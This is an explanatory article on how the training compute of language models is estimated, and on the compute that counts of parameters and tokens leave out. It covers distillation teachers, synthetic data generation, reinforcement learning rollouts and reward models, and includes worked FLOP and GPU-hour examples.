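# Training compute that a model's weights do not show: distillation teachers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

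## What training compute is and which parts of it go uncounted

Training compute is the total arithmetic done to produce a machine-learning model. For a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, outsiders usually estimate it from the size of the model and the length of its training text. This works well for a model that learns in one long run from text that people wrote. Developers now also train a model on the outputs of other models and on its own scored attempts at problems. The estimate leaves out much of the arithmetic behind these methods.

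A language model consists of parameters, also called weights: numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the computer combines the parameters with the tokens so far and obtains a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that does come next. A backward pass then works out, for each parameter, how a small change would alter the error, and the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

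### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate is a single product:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text.

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, explains that the computer must find gradients (the sensitivity of the error to small changes) for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to relate compute to model quality, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*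 (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, still uses the factor of six.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters, so N should be the number of parameters active for one token. According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token, and the company pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure about 33 times as large.

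The rule also leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. OpenAI could ignore it for GPT-3 and its contemporaries because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the attention term becomes as large as the parameter term when the sequence length is twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, would reach that point at about 86,000 tokens if it were as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek lengthened its training sequences from 4,000 tokens to one million, so the rule is rougher for such a model than for GPT-3, although DeepSeek also redesigned attention to use less compute on long sequences.

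Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The estimator multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak which the job achieves. *Estimation*, the methods page for the database of AI models run by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives typical utilisation for large training runs as 30–50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because developers often do not report utilisation and the estimator has to guess it.

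### Pre-training, post-training and distillation

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model acquires general abilities by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning so that it follows instructions or works through mathematical problems. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind. Counting only pre-training therefore left out little compute at that time. It leaves out more now, partly because post-training has grown and partly because other models contribute more to training.

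Distillation is the oldest way of using one model to train another. A developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version that compressed a group of models into one.

In the 2015 method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. An image classifier shown a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalises, which the label "BMW" alone lacks. On handwritten digits, this extra information cut a small network's test errors from 146 to 74, close to the 67 of its larger teacher. A language model student is trained to minimise the cross-entropy at each position, which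 is the negative sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the teacher's probability for the token times the logarithm of the student's. This calculation requires the teacher's probabilities, so someone has to run the teacher over the training text.

A student can be trained on the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities. The teacher generates responses to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them as on any other text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that this requires no access to the teacher's full probabilities. The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on sequences that the teacher produced. Once the student makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a kind of sequence that its training did not cover.

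On-policy distillation addresses that weakness by having the teacher grade the student's own answers. The student generates a response, and the teacher computes, in one forward pass, the probability it would have given each token. The update then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the student keeps changing, the developer needs new responses and grades throughout training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes this recurring computation and attempts to reduce it by storing and reusing the teacher's computations.

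Every form of distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs and train the student. The rule, when applied to the student's parameters and tokens, covers only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, required about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, according to Epoch AI, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities. A compute figure for DistilBERT alone therefore leaves out nearly all the compute used to produce those capabilities.

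Generating the teacher's outputs alone can take more compute than training the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. It estimates 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP for the student and 8.5 × 10^20 for the teacher, more than twice as much, excluding the teacher's own training. It then compares switching to on-policy distillation with continuing to fine-tune on the teacher's written answers, up to an extrapolated 2 million prompts. For the same student and target score, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the compute when the comparison left out generating the teacher's written answers, because the dataset already existed, and about a thirtieth when it included generating them.

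### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten, including the written answers used in distillation. Developers also use models to add reasoning steps to mathematical problems, rate the quality of documents, and filter out the poor ones. Meta's report on CWM gives an unusually clear list of the outside models involved. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B-A22B operated the software environments that supplied some of the training data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model turned records of running programs into prose, and solutions from DeepSeek-R1 entered through two public datasets. The calculation 6 × CWM's 32 billion parameters × tokens counts the compute used to train CWM on this text, but not the compute used to write it. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI puts the compute for generating synthetic data at about a quarter of the pre-training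 compute budget, and calls the case relatively extreme.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the training text itself. It generates several answers (rollouts) to a problem, and a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward. An update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For mathematics or code, a fixed rule or a set of software tests can do the scoring. Otherwise, developers often train another model, called a reward model, to score the rollouts. Generating a rollout takes a forward pass for each token, whether or not the answer proves useful, and running a reward model takes additional compute. An estimate that covers only the tokens used in updates omits the compute for generating rollouts and running the reward model.

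DeepSeek-V4 combines these practices in a way that makes its training compute hard to count. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also judged its own answers, which removed the conventional reward model but still took compute for every judgment. DeepSeek then trained a single model by on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers. This replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage in its earlier recipe, so the reinforcement learning updated the specialists' weights, and the released model acquired the results by imitating the specialists.

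### Direct and indirect compute

Direct compute is the forward and backward passes that update the model's own weights. Indirect compute is all other compute that shaped the model.

| Practice | Direct compute | Indirect compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Passes over the training text | Rating and filtering the text with other models |
| Distillation | The student's training passes | Training the teacher; running it to produce probabilities, answers or grades; generating the student's answers for grading |
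| Synthetic data | Passes over the generated text | Training and running the models that write, rewrite or filter it |
| Reinforcement learning | Passes that update the weights | Generating rollouts; training and running reward models |

Rollouts count as indirect compute, even though the model being trained generates them, because generating them does not change the weights. Training DeepSeek's specialist models also counts as indirect compute for the unified model, even though DeepSeek did all the work for one release.

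Direct compute belongs to one model by definition, but one teacher may train many students. Song and Zheng observe that developers can spread the compute for preparing a teacher over several uses. A total that includes indirect compute therefore needs an attribution rule for how much of a shared or earlier computation to count toward a given model. The Thinking Machines comparison used two such rules, one counting none of the compute used to create an existing dataset and the other counting all of it.

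A downloaded model reveals little of this. An open-weight release contains the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and the parameter values, so anyone can count the parameters and, for a mixture-of-experts model, work out how many are active. This gives N, but the release does not contain D. Two models of the same design take up the same disk space whether they trained on one trillion tokens or thirty, and the files need not include the training data or name the models that wrote, filtered or graded it. The figure of 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the technical report, and the company could have left it out.

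### Who needs the number

Regulators use training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Epoch AI and its co-authors list three advantages: a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Uncounted compute matters most for models close to a regulatory threshold. The 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP estimated above for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training is about 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The error in the estimation rule could exceed that gap, and so could a modest amount of compute from post-training or from other models, depending on what the law counts.

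Researchers need to know a model's training compute to measure efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute produces and how fast that improves. If a distilled student matches an older model with a small fraction of the older model's direct compute, researchers who compare only direct compute will attribute gains that came from the teacher to better training methods. Databases do not necessarily correct for this. For example, Epoch AI includes pre-training and post-training in its own estimates but excludes ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data.

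Readers face the same difficulty when they are told that a model was cheap to train, as many people were about DeepSeek's models in early 2025. The price given for the final training run may be accurate and still leave out the cost of training a teacher model, which somebody else paid.

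## Calculating the omitted compute, with a worked example

Most of the indirect compute can be estimated from the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass. A model runs both passes while it is learning, but only the forward pass when it writes text, supplies probabilities or scores an answer. The estimate also requires the number of tokens that each model processed, which can be much larger than the number the student trained on.

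In this invented example, a developer trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. People wrote 1.5 trillion of these, and a teacher model with 400 billion parameters supplies its probabilities for them. The other 0.5 trillion are what the developer kept from 2 trillion tokens that the teacher generated. The teacher is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The student then goes through reinforcement learning on a set of 100,000 problems. It works through the set ten times, each time writing 16 new answers of 10,000 tokens to every problem, which makes 1.6 × 10^11 tokens in total. Fixed software rules do the filtering and scoring and take almost no compute.

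| Item | Formula | FLOP in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Student's main run | 6 × student's parameters × training tokens | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens of existing text | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's written text | 2 × generator's parameters × tokens kept ÷ share kept | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 6 × student's parameters × rollout tokens | 7.7 × 10^21 |
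| Rollouts | 2 × student's parameters × rollout tokens | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| Teacher's own training | 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's training tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Writing the synthetic text took about 17 times as much compute as the student's main run. Supplying the probabilities took 12.5 times as much, and training the teacher took 375 times as much. Reinforcement learning took about a tenth of the compute of the main run. Epoch AI allows for a factor-of-three error in the compute figures it trusts most, so in a case like this the omitted compute would far exceed the stated uncertainty.

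### Running and training the teacher

For distillation from probabilities, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, put the whole calculation into one sum:

FLOP ≈ 3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) (a D_S + 3 b D_T)

F(N) is the compute per token of one forward pass through a model with N parameters, roughly 2N. S and T stand for student and teacher, and D is the number of tokens each was trained on. The factors a and b lie between 0 and 1 and determine what the developer counts. Setting a to 1 includes running the teacher over the student's text, and setting b to 1 includes training the teacher. A developer who borrows an existing teacher would use a = 1 and b = 0. A developer who trains a new teacher and stores its probabilities to use many times would use a = 0 and b = 1. The formula omits written text, filtering and reinforcement learning, which the table covers as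 separate items.

A teacher three times the student's size uses as much compute for one forward pass on a token as the student uses to train on it. The teacher in the example is 50 times the student's size, so supplying probabilities for a token takes about 17 times the compute of training the student on it.

Synthetic text takes more compute because some generated tokens are rejected. For each token the student trains on, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is the generator's parameter count divided by three times the student's, then divided by the share of generated tokens kept. In the example, this ratio is 67. Training the student on the same synthetic text several times lowers the ratio, because the generator writes the text only once. The teacher also calculates a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so a developer who saves these probabilities during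 generation doesn't need a second pass to obtain them.

Training the teacher takes by far the most compute, but it would have taken the same amount if the student did not exist, so the total depends mainly on how much of it the attribution rule assigns to the student. The teacher may also have had its own teachers. For example, in *It's All Training* (2026), the French company Pleias and its academic partners describe fine-tuning their generators on 133 million tokens from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then using them to write a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens for training small models. Even if Gemini had a trillion active parameters (Google has not published the number), writing those 133 million tokens would have taken less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train Gemini.

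### Filtering with a judge model

If a judge model filters the generated text, the extra compute is 2 × the judge's parameters × the tokens it processes × the number of passes. The token count includes rejected text as well as accepted text. An 8-billion-parameter judge that processed all 2 trillion generated tokens once would add 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP to the example, a third of the student's main run.

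Judging can take more compute than writing when the judge reads each text many times. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to write conversations that ended in two alternative answers, and a 32-billion-parameter judge to choose between them by a majority of 32 votes. The judge is four times the generator's size and reads everything 32 times, so it needs 128 times the generator's compute if it reads about as many tokens per vote as the generator wrote. At commercial prices per token, the paper's 105,000 conversations about everyday requests cost $15.56 to generate and $1,052.67 to judge, a ratio of 68. In this section's worked example, 32 readings by the 8-billion-parameter judge would take 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what the teacher's probabilities take.

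### Reinforcement learning

Each rollout token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. If every rollout enters an update, generation therefore takes a third as many FLOP as the updates, whatever the size of the model. Developers may discard some rollouts, for instance when all the answers to a problem earn the same score, which leaves no difference for the student to learn from. If only a quarter of the tokens in the example reached an update, the updates would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than generating the rollouts.

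Other models can add more passes. *CTRL* (2026) describes a setup for GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same problem. In this setup, the training program also runs a reference model over every rollout to limit how far the updates can move the student. The reference model is usually a frozen earlier copy of the student, and running it would add 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in the example. *SortedRL* (2026) lists two more models that some methods use: a reward model, and a critic that predicts the reward and trains alongside the student. If all three were as large as the student, reinforcement learning would take 20 FLOP per parameter per rollout token instead of 8.

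A large scorer adds much more compute. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher scored every rollout, its forward passes would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the student's main run. They would take the same amount in on-policy distillation with this teacher.

### Changing the assumptions

The compute needed for the synthetic text depends mostly on the size of the generator. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters would write the same 2 trillion tokens for 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 7% of the compute in the student's main run, while the 400-billion-parameter teacher used 17 times as much as that run. A small generator may be good enough for some purposes. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rewrite web pages, for example as mathematical problems, and trained students on a mixture of the results and ordinary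 web text. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 16.85 with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 17.06 with 12 billion and 16.69 with 27 billion. A more complicated rewriting instruction benefited from a 4-billion-parameter generator. These experiments concern rewriting, where the source page supplies the content, and each student trained on only 21 billion tokens, so they do not establish that a small model can write difficult reasoning for a larger one.

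Generation can also be a minority of the total in practice. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training and running the generator took 27% of all GPU-hours for a 400-million-parameter student and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter student.

For a finished dataset of a given size, the compute needed to generate the text is inversely proportional to the share the developer keeps. In the example, generation would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the developer kept everything and 8 × 10^24 FLOP if it kept 5%. At about 1%, it would match the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who reports only the size of the finished dataset omits the share kept, and outsiders can't work it out from the dataset.

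A developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students, which reduces the teacher compute per student but not the total. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) and *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), the teacher processes the text in advance and the developer keeps only a small selection of its probabilities at each position, so the student's training run includes no teacher computation. A log of that run would omit the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. The developer would need to train at least 13 students of the same kind for each one's equal share of this amount to be less than the compute of its own main run.

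Storage limits how much the developer can keep. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) calculates that, for a teacher with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, keeping a value for every token takes 303,872 bytes per position, while keeping only the 256 most probable takes 1,536. For the 1.5 trillion tokens in the example, the totals are about 456 petabytes and 2.3 petabytes. The paper proposes storing the teacher's final internal state instead, which takes 8,192 bytes per position in this case. Anyone who has the teacher's output layer can calculate the full set of probabilities from that state, using 0.6 to 2.1 billion FLOP per token across the teachers examined. A new forward pass of a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes 800 billion FLOP per token. On-policy distillation gains much less from storage, because each student generates different answers.

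A mixture-of-experts teacher would need less compute for every teacher item. With 49 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, it would need 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP to write the text, 1.5 × 10^23 to compute the probabilities and 4.4 × 10^24 for its own training. Each figure is about an eighth of the dense teacher's but still larger than the compute for the student's main run.

### Why generation takes more GPU time

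A FLOP takes longer in generation than in training because the GPU does less arithmetic each time it moves the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so the GPU can apply each weight to thousands of tokens after moving it once. A model generating text cannot begin a token until it has chosen the previous one, so a GPU producing a single answer has to move all the weights for each token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

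An H100, Nvidia's standard training GPU of recent years, needs to perform about 300 FLOP for every byte it moves if its fastest 16-bit units are to stay busy, according to *ReplaySSM* (2026). A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and takes part in 2 FLOP per token, so a single answer supplies only 1 FLOP per byte. Generating many answers at once helps, since they can all use the same weights. But each answer also has a cache, which holds intermediate results for its earlier tokens. The GPU has to read this cache at every step, and it grows with the answer. In the terms of *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the ratio depends on four quantities:

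FLOP per byte = B × f ÷ (W + B × m)

B is the number of answers in progress, f the FLOP per token, W the size of the weights in bytes and m the size of one answer's cache in bytes. For the 8-billion-parameter student, f is 16 billion and W is 16 billion bytes. Suppose each token adds 130,000 bytes to the cache. An answer halfway to 10,000 tokens then has a cache of 0.65 billion bytes. Generating forty answers at a time gives about 15 FLOP per byte, a twentieth of what the H100 needs, so utilisation would be about 5% at best. Adding more answers cannot raise the ratio above 25, and the GPU would run out of memory long before the ratio got that high.

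A model uses a GPU more efficiently when reading existing text than when writing, because all the tokens are available at once. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP when writing as when reading a prompt. A teacher that supplies probabilities for existing text only reads, so it can use a GPU about as efficiently as a training run does. Mixture-of-experts models lose some of this advantage because the tokens in a batch use different experts, so the GPU moves many weights and applies each to fewer tokens.

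Reported GPU-hours support a low utilisation figure for generation. Niklaus and colleagues list the REWIRE dataset, for which a 70-billion-parameter model generated 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 H100-hours. Dividing the FLOP for those tokens by the FLOP the H100s could have performed in that time at their peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second gives a utilisation of 4.5%. For their own dataset, a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 486 billion tokens in 14,700 H100-hours, which gives about 3%. Both figures omit the compute used to read the source pages. Including it would double utilisation if the pages were as long as the rewritten versions.

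*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about this figure.

The next table converts the example's FLOP into H100-hours, with 40% utilisation for training and reading and 5% for writing.

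| Item | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own training | 3.6 × 10^25 | 25 million |
| Teacher's written text | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.0 million |
| Teacher's probabilities | 1.2 × 10^24 | 840,000 |
| Student's main run | 9.6 × 10^22 | 67,000 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 7.7 × 10^21 | 5,400 |
| Rollouts | 2.6 × 10^21 | 14,000 |

Generating text takes a third more FLOP than computing probabilities but nearly 11 times the GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu use, generating the text would cost $18 million and the student's main run about $135,000. In reinforcement learning, rollouts take a third of the updates' FLOP but almost three times their GPU-hours. Similarly, if an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the 2 trillion tokens, it would use a third of the FLOP of the student's main run but 2.7 times the GPU-hours.

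These assumptions put rollouts at 73% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65–72% in two training setups, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, collects earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%. Longer answers raise the share. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Some GPUs do no arithmetic for part of that time, because the update has to wait for the longest answer in the batch. The GPU that finished first stood idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

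Some methods save time by doing extra arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a procedure that uses little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. Checking wrong guesses wastes FLOP, but the hardware loads the main model's weights from memory less often. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Speculative decoding can therefore raise the FLOP count of a training run while reducing its GPU-hours.

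The Pleias corpus shows how uncertain the conversion to FLOP is for a real dataset. Training one 600-million-parameter model took 843 GPU-hours, and its quarter share of generating the corpus took 1,536. By the 6 FLOP rule, training took 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If a 12-billion-parameter model, the size of one of the generators, wrote all 80 billion tokens, the quarter share of generation took 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, slightly less than training. The developers assume 20% utilisation, which gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the same share, about twice the training figure. Prompts may account for some of the difference between the two generation estimates, and an overestimate of utilisation for the rest.

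### What the formulas neglect

All the figures above leave out attention. If the student in the example has a width of 4,096, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives an attention term about a fifth the size of the parameter term for 10,000-token answers, and twice its size for 100,000-token answers. In smaller models, the error becomes significant at shorter lengths. Busbridge and colleagues, whose smallest model had 143 million parameters, considered 2N too inaccurate even for 4,096-token sequences and added correction terms that shrink as the model grows.

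Processing a prompt also takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the teacher generated its 2 trillion tokens by rewriting documents of the same length, processing those documents would take another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This would double the FLOP for the synthetic text but add only about an eighth to its GPU-hours, because GPUs process prompts much more efficiently than they generate text.

The formulas cover only the work behind the finished model. Developers also run experiments, restart failed jobs and throw away whole datasets. Pleias and its partners logged 10,804 GPU-hours of generation, of which at most 6,145 went into the final corpus. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share over roughly the following year at 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax.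 The rest of the spending includes synthetic data as well as experiments and unreleased models, so it overlaps with the items calculated above. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

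## Experiments on learning from another model's outputs

Training a teacher can take far more compute than training its student, without a proportionate improvement in the student. To measure the improvement, researchers train similar students with different teachers, or with none, and compare the results. Most of these experiments concern pre-training, but in a few, developers of reasoning models have compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the student itself.

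### How much a better teacher helps

Early reports conflicted on whether distillation helps in pre-training. The developers of several model families, including Google's Gemma, had obtained better models with it, while one research group had found that it produced worse models than ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large controlled study to find out when it helps. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. To isolate the teacher's effect, they trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the actual next token in the text. They measured cross-entropy on held-out text, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the actual next token.

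The experiments varied the students and the teachers separately. Six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, taught students of many sizes under several compute budgets. Each of these teachers had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. In other runs, students of four fixed sizes learned from teachers with different ratios of training tokens to parameters. The researchers also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained the students for different lengths of time.

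The teacher's size and training data turned out to affect the student only through the teacher's own cross-entropy. Two teachers that predict text equally well are therefore interchangeable, even if one of them took much more compute to train. The researchers fitted this law to the results:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L*))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's cross-entropy and L_T is the teacher's. L* is the cross-entropy the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens it is trained on, and the remaining symbols are positive constants estimated from the experiments. Everything after the first L_T is the amount by which the student's cross-entropy exceeds the teacher's. The last factor makes this gap smaller for larger students and longer training,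 and the factor in square brackets compares the teacher's cross-entropy with L*.

The law predicted the measured cross-entropies to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used to fit it. In some runs the student did slightly better than its teacher. The formula cannot reproduce this, because the shortfall it predicts is always positive.

The law also describes how a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the shortfall grows. The student benefits until the shortfall starts to grow faster than L_T falls, and then gets worse as the teacher improves further. The experiments support this account. In every case, the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's increased with the teacher's ability, so better teachers were harder to imitate.

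*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that developers could predict the best teacher size from the student's size alone. In its experiments, teachers of various sizes were cut down to smaller students, and each student was trained to imitate its original teacher. The best teacher size was the one that produced the best student. Busbridge and colleagues treat the proposed rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters. A small teacher trained for much longer can be as good as a larger one, and can likewise be too good for a given student.

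A teacher's training compute is therefore a poor measure of what its student gained. If a developer doubles that compute to train a stronger teacher, the student may improve, stay the same or get worse, but a compute total that includes the teacher's will rise regardless.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which parts of the teacher's compute the developer counts. For each way of counting, Busbridge and colleagues used their law to find the best student of a given size for a given compute budget, and compared the results with ordinary training on the same budget.

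If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better student up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because it can approach the best cross-entropy possible for a model of that size, while a distilled student is limited by its teacher. Larger students need more compute before ordinary training catches up. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training gives the better student at every budget and student size in the study. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since ordinary training directly minimises the cross-entropy they use to judge the student.

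The same distillation run can be more or less efficient than ordinary training, depending on how much of the teacher's training compute is attributed to each student. In a hypothetical example, ordinary training takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain quality. Distillation reaches it with 1 × 10^23, including running the teacher, but training the teacher took 2 × 10^24. With one student, the total is 2.1 × 10^24, seven times the compute of ordinary training. If 20 students share the teacher's training compute equally, each one's total is 2 × 10^23, a third less than ordinary training. With ten students, the two methods use the same compute per student.

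The result also helps to interpret a compute figure as a sign of capability. Within the range where distillation helps, training an equally good model of the same size without distillation would take more compute than the student's own training but less than the student's and teacher's training combined. A figure that covers only the student's own training therefore understates its capability, and one that includes all of the teacher's training overstates it. The experiments don't support counting the same percentage of the teacher's compute for every student.

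A developer that divides its compute optimally would still use much of it on the teacher. Under the law, if the student has up to about 3 billion parameters and the total budget is 10^21 FLOP or less, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. With 10^25 FLOP or more, training a student of that size should take about half, and running the teacher should take nearly all the rest. For a student above 10 billion parameters with the same budget, the best division is roughly equal between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. An estimate that covered only the student's training would then be too low by a factor of about three. The figures for large budgets are extrapolations, because by the 6 FLOP rule, training even the study's largest model on its largest dataset would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

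The best teacher in these calculations is only slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher takes so much compute. Developers often use much larger teachers that they have already built for other purposes. That can be sensible, since the teacher's training compute is already spent, but it makes the gap between direct and total compute larger than it would be under the law's recommended division.

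### Distilling a reasoning model or training it by reinforcement learning

A developer that wants a small model to solve hard mathematical problems can apply reinforcement learning to it, or can first apply reinforcement learning to a large model and then distil that model into the small one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the second approach and the release of several small models trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that distillation from R1 gave a better model of that size.

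Comparing only the two small models' own training leaves out the training that produced R1. DeepSeek first made R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, a large pre-trained model. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, so the run generated at most about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

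R1 itself then went through two more stages of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning in between, and the final stage ran for 1,700 steps. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek trained reward models. It trained one of them on 66,000 pairs of answers, after DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times to decide which answer was better.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives GPU-hours as well as scores for a similar comparison. Alibaba trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own answers. The scores below are percentages on two years of the AIME, a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

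| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. These hours exclude the teacher's training, the pre-training of the 8-billion-parameter model and the earlier distillation that brought it to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. The model trained with reinforcement learning had also gone through that earlier distillation, so the experiment compares two ways to continue training a distilled model, not training with and without a teacher.

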